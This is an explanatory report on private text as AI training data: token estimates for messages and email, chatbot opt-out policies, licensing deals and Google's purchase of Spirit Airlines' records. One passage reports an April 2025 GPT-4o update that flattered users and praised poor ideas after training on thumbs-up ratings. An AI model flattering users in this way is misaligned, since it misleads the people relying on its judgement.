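# Private and proprietary data as a source of AI training data

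## How much private text exists and how far it would postpone a shortage

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that developers have taken mostly from the public web, books, academic papers and public computer code. This supply is finite and training sets have grown fast, so researchers and companies have begun to ask whether they could turn to private text, such as messages, email, closed social media, company files and people's conversations with chatbots. Private text could matter because there is a great deal of it, and because models can learn things from it that public text leaves out, such as how an accountant closes the books at the end of a month. How much private text exists and what models can learn from it are separate questions, and the first can largely be answered with rough arithmetic.

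A *token* is the unit of text that a language model processes, about 0.8 of an English word. *Pre-training* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which use much less data to shape how the model answers and carries out tasks. *Non-public text* is text that search engines and web crawlers cannot reach. *Synthetic data* is training data that AI models generate. The *effective stock* of text is the amount left after removing low-quality text and counting useful repetition, since a model can benefit from seeing the same page several times. The *public-data limit*, which many people call the "data wall", is the point at which one training run would use all the usable public text. T stands for trillion.

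### When public text runs out

The standard forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public text at about 300T tokens, with a 90% interval of 100T to 1,000T. If training sets kept growing as they had, a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The researchers' first forecast, in 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised it because others found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than hand-picked collections, and that a model can train on the same data several times without much harm.

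Villalobos, Ho and colleagues give the derivation in the full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They start from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and assume about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510T tokens. They judge that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on, and that repeating this text during training multiplies the effective amount by three to five. The middle of both ranges gives about 400T, which is close to the headline figure given how wide its interval is.

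The date also depends on how developers spend their computing power. Many train a smaller model on more text than is ideal for its size, because a small model is cheaper to run. Epoch's date moves up to 2027 if they use five times the ideal number of tokens, and to 2025 if they use a hundred times.

The training sets that developers have disclosed in 2026 are well short of 300T tokens. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30T tokens of human-written material, according to the model's technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The start-up Thinking Machines trained Inkling, released in July, on 45T tokens, a count that includes images, audio and video as well as text, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. At Epoch's historical growth rate of about 2.4 times a year, a 45T set would reach 300T in the autumn of 2028. But disclosed sets have grown more slowly. Meta used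 15T tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, so growth from Llama 3 to Inkling was about 1.6 times a year, and at that rate training sets would reach 300T in 2030. The comparison is loose, since developers of the strongest models often do not disclose the size of their training sets.

Estimates based on computing power lead to a similar result. The 2024 forecast has the stock running out when a training run reaches about 5×10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary steps of a computer's arithmetic). In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundredth of that amount. Compute for leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. The stock would therefore run out in 2028 if we count from Grok 4's release in July 2025, or in 2029 if we count from mid-2026. Epoch's median forecast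 still looks about right, though it may prove a little early.

Microsoft's report also provides a check on the size of the stock, which Epoch could only infer from the number of results Google returned for sample words. Microsoft fetched about 1.2 trillion web pages. Filtering for policy, adult content and similar problems left 794 billion, removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left about 190 billion, not far from Epoch's 250 billion. Microsoft's general pipeline then kept only 4.6 billion of the remaining 73 billion English pages, or about 6%, whereas Epoch had allowed for 10% to 40%. Separate pipelines for science and code kept some of the others. If most developers are this strict, the effective stock probably lies in the lower part of Epoch's interval and the limit is nearer than Epoch's median estimate implies.

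### Counting what nobody can see

There is much less evidence about non-public text. Villalobos and colleagues present their estimate for closed platforms as accurate only to an order of magnitude, and show their working in an appendix.

Villalobos and colleagues begin with social media. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens each month. The researchers put this at 10T tokens a year, or 100T over ten years. Facebook draws 3.6% of web traffic, so if the amount of text on a site is proportional to its traffic, all closed platforms together hold 100T divided by 3.6%, or about 3,000T. The researchers repeat the calculation for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. The geometric mean of the four results (the fourth root of their product, which keeps one very large value from dominating) is 760T.

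| Platform | Stored text | Share of traffic | Implied total | Implied total, recalculated from the stated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100T | 3.6% | 3,000T | 1,900T |
| Instagram | 8T | 1.5% | 580T | 280T |
| Twitter | 17T | 1.3% | 1,370T | 920T |
| Reddit | 0.6T | 0.44% | 140T | 8T |
| Geometric mean | | | 760T | 250T |

The last column is lower in every row because the inputs in the appendix do not quite produce the results there. The discrepancy is largest for Reddit, where 60,000 posts a day at 48 tokens and 500,000 comments at 21 tokens make about 5 billion tokens a year, but Villalobos and colleagues give 75 billion. Reddit should not be in the average anyway, because it is public and they included it as a sanity check. Without it, the recalculated mean of the other three is about 790T, so the published figure still holds, partly by luck. The assumption about traffic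 is a bigger worry, because a video site can have many visits and little text. The four published totals differ by a factor of about twenty, which is what one would expect if visits were a poor guide to the amount of text.

Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a study of 6 million WhatsApp messages found an average length of 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens, which gives 165T tokens a year and a stock of over 1,000T after about six years. They seem to have multiplied 5.66 by 0.8, but if a token is 0.8 of a word, they should have divided, which gives about 7 tokens per message. With that correction, the yearly flow is nearly 260T tokens and the stock is more than 50% larger.

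Villalobos and colleagues do the division correctly for email. People receive about 100 trillion emails a year, most of them mass mailings. If 10% are unique and these average 50 words, that makes 500T words, or 625T tokens. But the paper compares this single year of email with the stock of text that closed platforms built up over a decade. People keep email for a long time, and five years of it at this rate would come to more than 3,000T tokens, roughly as much as the indexed web, the closed platforms and the messages combined. The errors in messages and email both make private text look scarcer than the paper's own assumptions imply.

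Independent estimates published in 2024 on the blog Educating Silicon put stored messages at 650T and stored email at 1,200T. The author starts from about 200 billion messages a day across the big apps, halves that because a message to a group probably counts once for each recipient, and assumes that companies hold about three years of history for three quarters of the traffic. For email, the author removes spam and copies to several recipients, which leaves 11 billion messages a day, about a third of Epoch's number, but then counts five years of them. The two sources differ by a factor of two or three on almost every step, yet both totals are in the high hundreds or low thousands of trillions. Neither author treats this agreement as a sign of precision, and I would not either, but it does make a tenfold error in the total less likely.

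Neither Villalobos and colleagues nor the blog Educating Silicon gives a separate figure for company files. Educating Silicon notes that people write far fewer documents than emails and that data is hard to get. There seems to be no published count in tokens. The closest figure is the blog's estimate of 20T tokens for private code, which is based on estimates that programmers have written one to three trillion lines in all, at about ten tokens a line. Even this may understate what companies could train on. The blog puts public code at 0.78T tokens, but Microsoft assembled 7.4T, mostly from public projects on GitHub, by including the history of changes and reviewers' comments along with the finished files. Companies keep such histories too, and if these increase the amount of private code in the same proportion, the total would be roughly 200T tokens, which is still small next to email.

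### A year or two of delay

For their total, Villalobos and colleagues take closed platforms and messages at about 1,000T each and add an upper estimate of similar size for the indexed web. That makes 3,000T tokens (email does not enter). Training sets have grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is the factor of 2.4 again, so the time it takes to grow from one stock to the other is

log₁₀(3,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.38 = 0.477 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 1.3 years.

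Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private text would postpone a shortage by about a year and a half. Correcting their errors, by counting 7 tokens per message and five years of email, raises the total to nearly 7,000 trillion tokens but the delay to only a little over two years. The growth rate of datasets matters about as much. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, and at that pace tripling the stock postpones a shortage by ten months. At the slower pace from Llama 3 to Inkling, it postpones one by a bit more than two years. When demand grows by the same factor every year, each tripling of supply adds the same short period, however many tokens it contains.

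Villalobos and colleagues think even their estimate of a year and a half is too optimistic, because training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to legal action. Microsoft's conduct fits this view. The company runs one of the world's largest email services but kept private customer data out of pre-training unless users had opted in or an agreement covered the use.

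Epoch also expects private text to be of lower quality. It argues that social media posts are probably well below web pages in quality, and that nobody has properly documented the quality of instant messages. A six-word message about when to meet, for example, is probably of little use for training. The calculation above assumes that private text passes a developer's filters at the same rate as web text. If it passes at a tenth of that rate, the additional 2,000T counts as 200T, and the delay shrinks from 1.3 years to two and a half months. However, Epoch's 2022 forecast undervalued ordinary web pages relative to books and papers, and filtering turned out to make up the difference. Something similar could happen with email, since much of it consists of people explaining things to each other in full sentences.

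Finally, private text is divided among rival companies, so no single developer could train on all 3,000T tokens even if the law allowed it. With Facebook's 100T, Meta could continue for about six weeks past the limit. Google, which holds around 400T tokens in Gmail by Educating Silicon's estimate, could continue for less than five months. Those 400T are nearly nine times Inkling's whole training set, and are small only relative to the demand that Epoch projects for the end of the decade.

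### What the industry expects to use instead

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data", and in early 2025 Elon Musk claimed that AI training had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports and disputes both remarks. Taken literally, Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that a leading company trained on 30T tokens a year later, when the usable public stock is probably in the hundreds of trillions. It makes more sense as a claim about the best text.

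The total amount of data in the world has almost no bearing on the supply of text, because it includes video, images, sensor logs and duplicates. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with private data, claims, perhaps correctly, that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data and that the rest amounts to more than 180 zettabytes (180 billion terabytes). At four bytes per token, the corrected estimate of 7,000T tokens of web pages, posts, messages and email would fit into about 28,000 terabytes, while 0.01% of 180 zettabytes is 18 million terabytes. A developer could therefore train on all of that text and still use far less than 0.01% of the world's data.

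OpenMined also cites Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, who has said that secure access to company data will be the foundation of AI, and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who has described a turn towards private systems built around customers' most sensitive records. Both sell products of this kind. They mostly describe an already trained model that reads a customer's files as it works, which adds nothing to anyone's pre-training set.

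Epoch has put more hope in synthetic data. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues compare this to all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Models can therefore produce enough text, but it is less certain whether they learn much from it. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can start to produce uniform, unrealistic text, and mixing in human writing only partly solves this. Synthetic data has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, was trained only on synthetic data.

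In *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, O'Brien (2024) expected the shortage to push companies towards either synthetic data or emails and text messages. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, confirmed at a United Nations event in May 2024 that the company had experimented with generating large amounts of synthetic data. But he thought it would be very strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. "Somehow that seems inefficient," he said (O'Brien, 2024).

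Opinion has since moved towards synthetic data and other methods that need no new private text. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* said that finding data for the largest training runs of 2030 may be challenging, but judged that the problem could be overcome with synthetic data and data from images, audio and video. This is more optimistic than the 2024 paper, which found the stock of images and video too small to make much difference. Two months later Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, wrote that the latest jump in performance was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight".

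AI developers in 2026 differ in their use of synthetic text. Microsoft used none in pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from its crawl, because it wanted the model to learn from human knowledge rather than from imitations of other models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that, at the end of Inkling's training, Thinking Machines used data generated by other companies' open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

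Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) suggests that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. This shortage is hard to see in the results because progress continued in 2025, after developers had learned to improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The essay also distinguishes quantity from *coverage*, meaning data on skills that the existing training set lacks altogether. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one. More chat messages would not fill that gap, but recordings of people at work might. The essay mentions recording researchers' screens as one way to teach models the parts of AI research that nobody writes down.

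## Training on users' chats and posts

An AI company's easiest source of private text is what its own users type. The company already stores the conversations, pays nothing for them, and usually needs only a clause in its terms and a switch in its settings menu to train on them. Under an *opt-out* rule, a company can use a person's data unless that person refuses, while an *opt-in* rule requires the person to agree first. Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) that most major chatbots still trained on consumers' conversations by default in September 2026.

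### From a conversation to a model

The May 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes how the company handled conversations with Gemini, its chatbot. While a setting called Keep Activity was on, Google stored each chat for 18 months, along with any files, photos and shared screens, and could use all of this to train its models. Human reviewers, some at outside firms, read a subset of the chats. They judged whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggested better ones, which Google used to improve later answers. Google kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

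Google disconnected chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a name or address that the user had typed would probably still be in the text, as the anoni.net community notes in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that only Microsoft committed to removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training. Anthropic has since said that it filters or obscures sensitive data. Contract workers who read chats for Meta told reporters in 2025 that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from the chats.

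The reviewers' corrections are post-training data, since a better answer is an example of how the model should respond. Google and Anthropic also disclose that they use conversations to improve safety classifiers, which are smaller models that detect scams, abuse and other harmful content. Companies rarely disclose whether they use chats in pre-training. They tend to refer to "training generative AI models" without naming a stage. Microsoft is an exception, since its limits on private customer data in MAI-Thinking-1 applied specifically to pre-training.

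Opting out does not prevent every use of a user's chats. If a Gemini user had turned Keep Activity off but then sent feedback on an answer, Google also received the user's last 24 hours of chats and could use them to develop its machine-learning technologies.

### What the policies allow

King and colleagues at Stanford compared the six US companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By one estimate, these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to more specific policies. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked from its sign-up screens and settings. This produced 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. The team coded them by hand, mainly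 against California's consumer privacy law, and a second member checked each person's work.

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its policies do not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that it may keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". The conclusion covers Anthropic only because it changed its policy after May, while the team was preparing the paper.

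The researchers also assume that a company whose privacy policy says it "may" train on chats does so, unless the company explicitly denies it. This is a fair guess about companies that are short of good data, but a privacy policy shows only what a company permits itself to do, not what share of chats it uses for training.

Companies typically leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees, whereas individuals have to ask for their data to be left out. King and colleagues found that four of the six companies appeared to train on minors' chats, though Google did so only if a teenager opted in. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not allow users under 18.

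### Anthropic changes its default

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats with Claude unless they had explicitly agreed. That month, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that users would have to choose whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up with the training switch already on, and new users were given the same choice when they signed up. Anthropic first set a deadline of 28 September, then moved it to 8 October. After that, existing users had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude.

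The change applied only to new or resumed conversations on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code. It exempted Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API (which other companies' software uses to call the model). Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training and kept it at 30 days for those who refused. It also promised not to use deleted conversations in future training.

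Anthropic presents the change as a request for permission, writing in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to terms of service. Both descriptions fit the pop-up. Every existing user had to press a button to continue, so in that sense everybody chose, but anyone who accepted without touching the switch agreed to training, and refusing took an extra step. King and colleagues call the new rule opt-out in the main text of their paper but describe the change backwards in a footnote.

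Wheeler's label is the better one, because most people don't change default settings. Wheeler also notes that Anthropic invoked its "legitimate interest" in making AI beneficial. In the European Union, legitimate interest is a legal basis for using personal data without consent, so it would be odd to rely on it if the click were meant as consent.

Anthropic said it made the change because conversations would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It gave no figure for either improvement. The longer storage makes sense for the same reasons, since developing a model takes far longer than 30 days. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, reported for TechCrunch that when asked what had prompted the change, the company pointed to its blog post.

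Some objections apply to every company that trains on users' chats by default. King and colleagues argue that users cannot know what they are agreeing to, because nobody can isolate the effect of one conversation on a model. Stored chats are also a target for hackers and legal demands, and five years of them reveal much more about a person than a month does. The researchers want lawmakers to require opt-in consent. The best argument against this is that a training set drawn only from people who sought out the setting and turned it on would probably be small and unrepresentative. Microsoft defends its use of consumer conversations by saying that more varied ones help its models serve regional languages and cultures.

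### The other companies

The table's entries for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft reflect the policies King and colleagues read in 2025, and the entry for Google gives the rules as of early November 2026. A dash means the Stanford comparison gives no rule.

| Company | Default for consumers | How to refuse | Storage | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Trains on chats | Switch in settings, or a temporary chat | Indefinite; 30 days for temporary chats | No training unless the organisation opts in |
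| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats; switch already on | Switch in privacy settings | Five years; 30 days after refusal | No training |
| Google (Gemini) | Trains on adults' chats | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | 18 months; 72 hours after refusal | No training without the organisation's permission |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Trains on chats | No clear route | No fixed limit | – |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Trains on chats, but not on the contents of uploaded files | Switch in settings | Limited period | Typically no training |

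OpenAI has gradually made it easier for users to keep their data out of training. In March 2023 it stopped training on API data by default. A month later it let ChatGPT users turn training off, but those who did lost their chat history. In 2024 it let them turn training off without losing their history. The setting is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing.

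Google kept chat history and training under a single setting for much longer. In early November 2026 a user of the forum Hacker News pointed out that Google also trained on paying subscribers' chats. On 17 November McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that Gemini would get separate settings for history and training. According to McNeal, Google says that training is now off by default, but McNeal does not specify whether this applies to existing users as well as new ones. If it does, Google has given up training on most of its consumer chats, since few people switch such a setting on, and this would suggest that it can manage without them. One drawback of the change is that Google will now store the chats of people who keep no history for around two months, up from 72 hours.

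Two weeks later Google made a similar change for search. Earlier in 2026 it had made AI training a condition of keeping your history in Search, Maps, Shopping, Translate and several other services, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny summarised in *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026). The new setting, which Google announced in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), lets people keep their history and opt out of training. The setting applies only to future activity. Google did not explain why it reversed the policy.

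Meta's practices affect the most private text because it runs the largest messaging apps. King and colleagues report that Meta trains on posts, photos, captions and conversations with Meta AI, but not on private messages. The stock of messages, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated at over a thousand trillion tokens, therefore remains unused even by the company best placed to use it. WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta AI.

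Social networks have done something similar with posts. In September 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had begun training on users' posts by default without telling them (Brice, *LinkedIn, Facebook, and Instagram are hoovering up your data*, 2024). X had turned on a similar setting that summer for Grok, the chatbot built into the network. Both let users opt out, and *Your Data Is Being Used to Train AI* (Rumage, 2026) explains how. Many of these posts are public, so they add less new text than chats do, but the platform already has all of them in order, with replies and reactions, and does not need to crawl for them.

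Guides like Rumage's are a large part of the public response. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has published *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. These guides help their readers, who are probably only a small share of users. Open anger has had more effect. In 2025, when ChatGPT users discovered that conversations they had shared by link were appearing in search results, OpenAI withdrew the feature.

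### Apple's alternative

Apple says it does not train its models on users' private data, but a model that summarises emails should learn from text that resembles real emails. In April 2025 Apple described a way to address this by combining synthetic data with *differential privacy*, a method that adds noise to limit what a result can reveal about any one person.

Apple has a language model write many invented emails on different topics, and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sends these lists to the devices of people who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of the owner's recent emails, which stay on the device, and picks the closest match. It then reports its choice with random noise added, which makes any single report unreliable, but popular choices still stand out when Apple combines a great many reports. Apple uses the most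 popular invented emails to build training and test data.

The method shows Apple which of its invented emails are realistic. It cannot add anything that the language model could not already write, so it helps match what people typically do but hardly helps fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Training on the conversations themselves does not have this limit.

### How much users write

OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At an assumed 50 tokens each, users write

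2.5 billion × 365 × 50 ≈ 46 trillion tokens a year.

The average length is uncertain, so the table also gives the result for 20 and 100 tokens. The last two columns compare a year of prompts with Epoch's effective stock of 300T tokens of public text, and show how long those prompts would postpone a shortage if training sets grew 2.4-fold a year.

| Tokens per prompt | Text per year | Share of public stock | Delay |
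|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18T | 6% | 0.8 months |
| 50 | 46T | 15% | 1.9 months |
| 100 | 91T | 30% | 3.6 months |

In the middle case, ChatGPT's users type about as much text in a year as Thinking Machines used to train Inkling, but this adds only two months. If traffic has doubled since mid-2025, the bottom row applies at 50 tokens a prompt. The chatbot's replies would add a lot more text, but they are synthetic data, which a developer can generate without users.

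Even these figures overstate how much useful training data chats contain. Some users refuse to let their chats be used for training, and business accounts are mostly exempt. Many people make the same few requests, such as for a more polite version of an email, and a prompt like "make it shorter" means nothing on its own. Many prompts are long because the user has pasted in an article, a homework question or public code that is already on the web. If chats passed a developer's filters at the same 6% rate as Microsoft's English web pages, 46T tokens would leave under 3T, less than a tenth of what Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1.

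### What chats can teach

Chats are more useful as a record of people trying to get something done. Suppose a programmer asks for a fix, tries it, and pastes back the error message it caused. The model suggests a second fix, the programmer points out that it would break another part of the program, and the third attempt works. The public web may contain the finished code, but it rarely contains the two failures or the reason the second one was wrong. This is close to what Forethought means by coverage, and it probably explains why Anthropic's terms mention coding sessions alongside chats. However, much of the most specialised work takes place in business accounts, which AI developers have promised not to train on.

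OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows that a developer may need only a little of this data. OpenAI took prompts that customers had typed into a test version of its models, removed near-duplicates and personal details, and allowed at most 200 from any one user. Paid workers wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the results. People preferred answers from a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In nearly four out of five comparisons, they also preferred the largest InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on two public collections of language tasks. OpenAI said this was because the public collections consisted mostly of tasks with short, checkable answers, while customers mostly wanted help with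 writing and brainstorming.

The experiment used roughly 60,000 customer prompts. ChatGPT, at 2.5 billion prompts a day, receives that many in about two seconds. The workers' answers and rankings also contributed, so the experiment does not isolate the value of the prompts. But it suggests that knowing what people ask for can matter a good deal even when the number of prompts is small.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, later gathered training data without paid workers. The model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In 2025 the company began to retrain the model on these reactions several times a day, rewarding accepted suggestions and penalising the rest. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Because the training rewarded acceptance, these figures are better evidence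 of fewer interruptions than of better programs.

Rewarding a model for answers that users like can also teach it to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the updated model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A developer that trains on both corrections and ratings has to distinguish a programmer's correction of failed code, which is evidence about the code, from a thumbs-up, which may show only that the user enjoyed the answer.

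## Buying company records and licensed archives

A developer that wants more than its own users' chats has to use text that others own. It can pay a publisher or a website for a licence. If it supplies software to other businesses, it can write terms that let it train on what those customers store. It can also buy a company's internal records outright, as Google did in 2026 with the emails, chats and code of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier.

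### Licences for published text

The best-known licences cover text that was mostly already on the web. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts and comments, and OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, is worth about $250 million, according to *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Under a 2025 agreement, Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

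Licensing Reddit's posts gives Google a steady feed of new ones and protection from a lawsuit like the one Reddit brought against Anthropic in 2025. It gives Google little extra text, because the posts are public and Google could have crawled almost all of them. The marketing news site PPC Land puts Reddit's licensing income at $36 million in a single quarter.

News archives include articles that paywalls hide from crawlers, but they are small. A newspaper that published 200 articles a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would produce 7.3 billion tokens in a century, about 0.002% of Epoch's 300T stock of public text. Careful editing probably makes those tokens more useful than average. OpenAI and Amazon are also paying to show and summarise current articles in their products, and for legal certainty, which can be worth a lot. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors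 whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Some deals provide only access. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, mentions an academic publisher that has made selected books available for retrieval, where an AI research tool looks up passages as it answers a question. 虎嗅网 lists the $300 million deal between Elon Musk's company xAI and the messaging app Telegram alongside the licences. Telegram's founder announced that deal in 2025 as payment for putting the chatbot Grok into the app, so it was not a purchase of messages.

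### What software suppliers' terms allow

Office software suppliers hold the messages, meeting records and files of companies still in business, far more data than anyone could buy from failed companies. Three of these suppliers have faced protests over terms that seemed to permit AI training on customer data.

In August 2023, users of the video-meeting service Zoom noticed that its terms let it use customers' content for machine learning, including training. Zoom replied that it used meetings this way only with customers' consent, for features such as automatic summaries. It first added a promise to ask for consent, then a few days later ruled out training AI models on customers' audio, video and chats altogether.

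Slack, a workplace chat service, had a similar dispute in May 2024. It stated in its privacy principles that it analysed customers' messages and files to develop AI models, and companies had to email Slack to opt out. Slack said it used the data for small models that suggest channels and emoji or rank search results, and never for a large language model. It rewrote the page to make this clear but kept the opt-out system.

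A month later Adobe asked users of Photoshop and its other programs to accept terms under which it could access their work by "automated and manual methods". Many artists took this as permission to train an image generator on their pictures. Adobe said it had never trained its generator, Firefly, on customers' work, and committed in the terms not to do so.

All three companies had claimed broader rights than they said they used, and they narrowed the wording when customers complained. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, has however started to use customers' data. In March 2026 it changed its terms so that it could train on individual users' sessions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out (SmarterArticles, *Your Commits Are for Sale*, 2026). GitHub also promised not to train on private code "at rest", meaning code that it only stores. Code that Copilot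 reads during a session is not at rest, so some private code can probably still be used for training.

Like Cursor's data, Copilot sessions show how a programmer reacts to a model's work, but they do not give Microsoft the far larger body of private code that GitHub stores. SmarterArticles reports that Google tried to buy rights to private code in June 2026, when it emailed developers of popular Android apps and offered to pay for non-exclusive rights to their code and archived projects. The email did not mention AI, but a page it linked to did.

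### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. Its remaining assets included a record of almost everything its employees had done on a computer since 2018, and in some systems long before that. At an auction on 14 August, Google bid $10 million for this data. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, came second with $7.5 million.

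PPC Land gives the fullest account of the list attached to the sale agreement. It includes:

- 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million records from Microsoft Teams (a workplace chat service) and about 38 million stored files
- 667,563 requests to the IT department
- about 30 million lines of code, with 372,585 saved changes and 43,170 proposed changes, many with reviewers' comments
- fares, bookings, maintenance jobs, crew schedules, payroll, board presentations and successive drafts of contracts

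Spirit excluded 97.5 million customer profiles, its loyalty scheme and 31 million recorded calls from the sale. It reserved the right to sell its customer list separately to hotel and travel companies.

Before Google receives anything, a contractor has to remove or replace details that could identify people. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Google chooses this contractor and pays for the work. The contractor also has to preserve the links between records. If it replaces a mechanic's name with a code, for example, the same code has to appear in that person's emails, IT requests and time cards. Without these links, Google could not follow a piece of work from one system to the next. But the links also let anyone who recognises the mechanic in one record find the rest of that person's records.

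According to PPC Land, the privacy lawyer Alan Chapell accused Google of inconsistency. In two competition cases, Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals, arguing that the data is nearly impossible to anonymise. Chapell's criticism is reasonable, since emails are hardly easier to anonymise than search queries.

The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and the court postponed its decision. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would receive no personal information from the dataset. In October, 121 members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to stop the deal. They argued that removing names and email addresses does not necessarily make data anonymous, according to *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026).

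Google then agreed to stricter terms, which Spirit filed with the court on 9 November. They exclude employees' medical records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent reviewer, whom the union helps choose, must examine the contractor's work. The union withdrew its objection on condition that the court's order matched these terms, as Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* explains. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the procedure complied with data protection law.

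Google probably gave up little that it wanted, since a model would learn nothing about running an airline from drug tests. The remaining risk comes from the emails and chats. In *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, says that when a dataset like this is copied, licensed or breached, someone always finds a way to connect the data points. The August agreement let Google pass the data on to others who accepted the same restrictions.

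### How much text Google bought

The number of emails is uncertain. SmarterArticles reports that a court filing released in November raised the totals to about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million files, but news reports of the judge's approval still used the August figures.

The larger count is more plausible. The August list's figure of 100 million emails across 80,000 accounts works out to 1,250 per account over eight years, or about three a week. That is very low for office workers, even if many accounts were active for only part of the time. The larger count, 1.9 billion, works out to about eight a day. The August figures for emails and chats are also suspiciously round, since the same list includes an exact number of IT requests.

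At 62.5 tokens an email and 7 a chat message, the averages used earlier for the world's private text, the larger figures give

1.9 billion × 62.5 + 664 million × 7 ≈ 119 billion + 5 billion ≈ 0.12T tokens.

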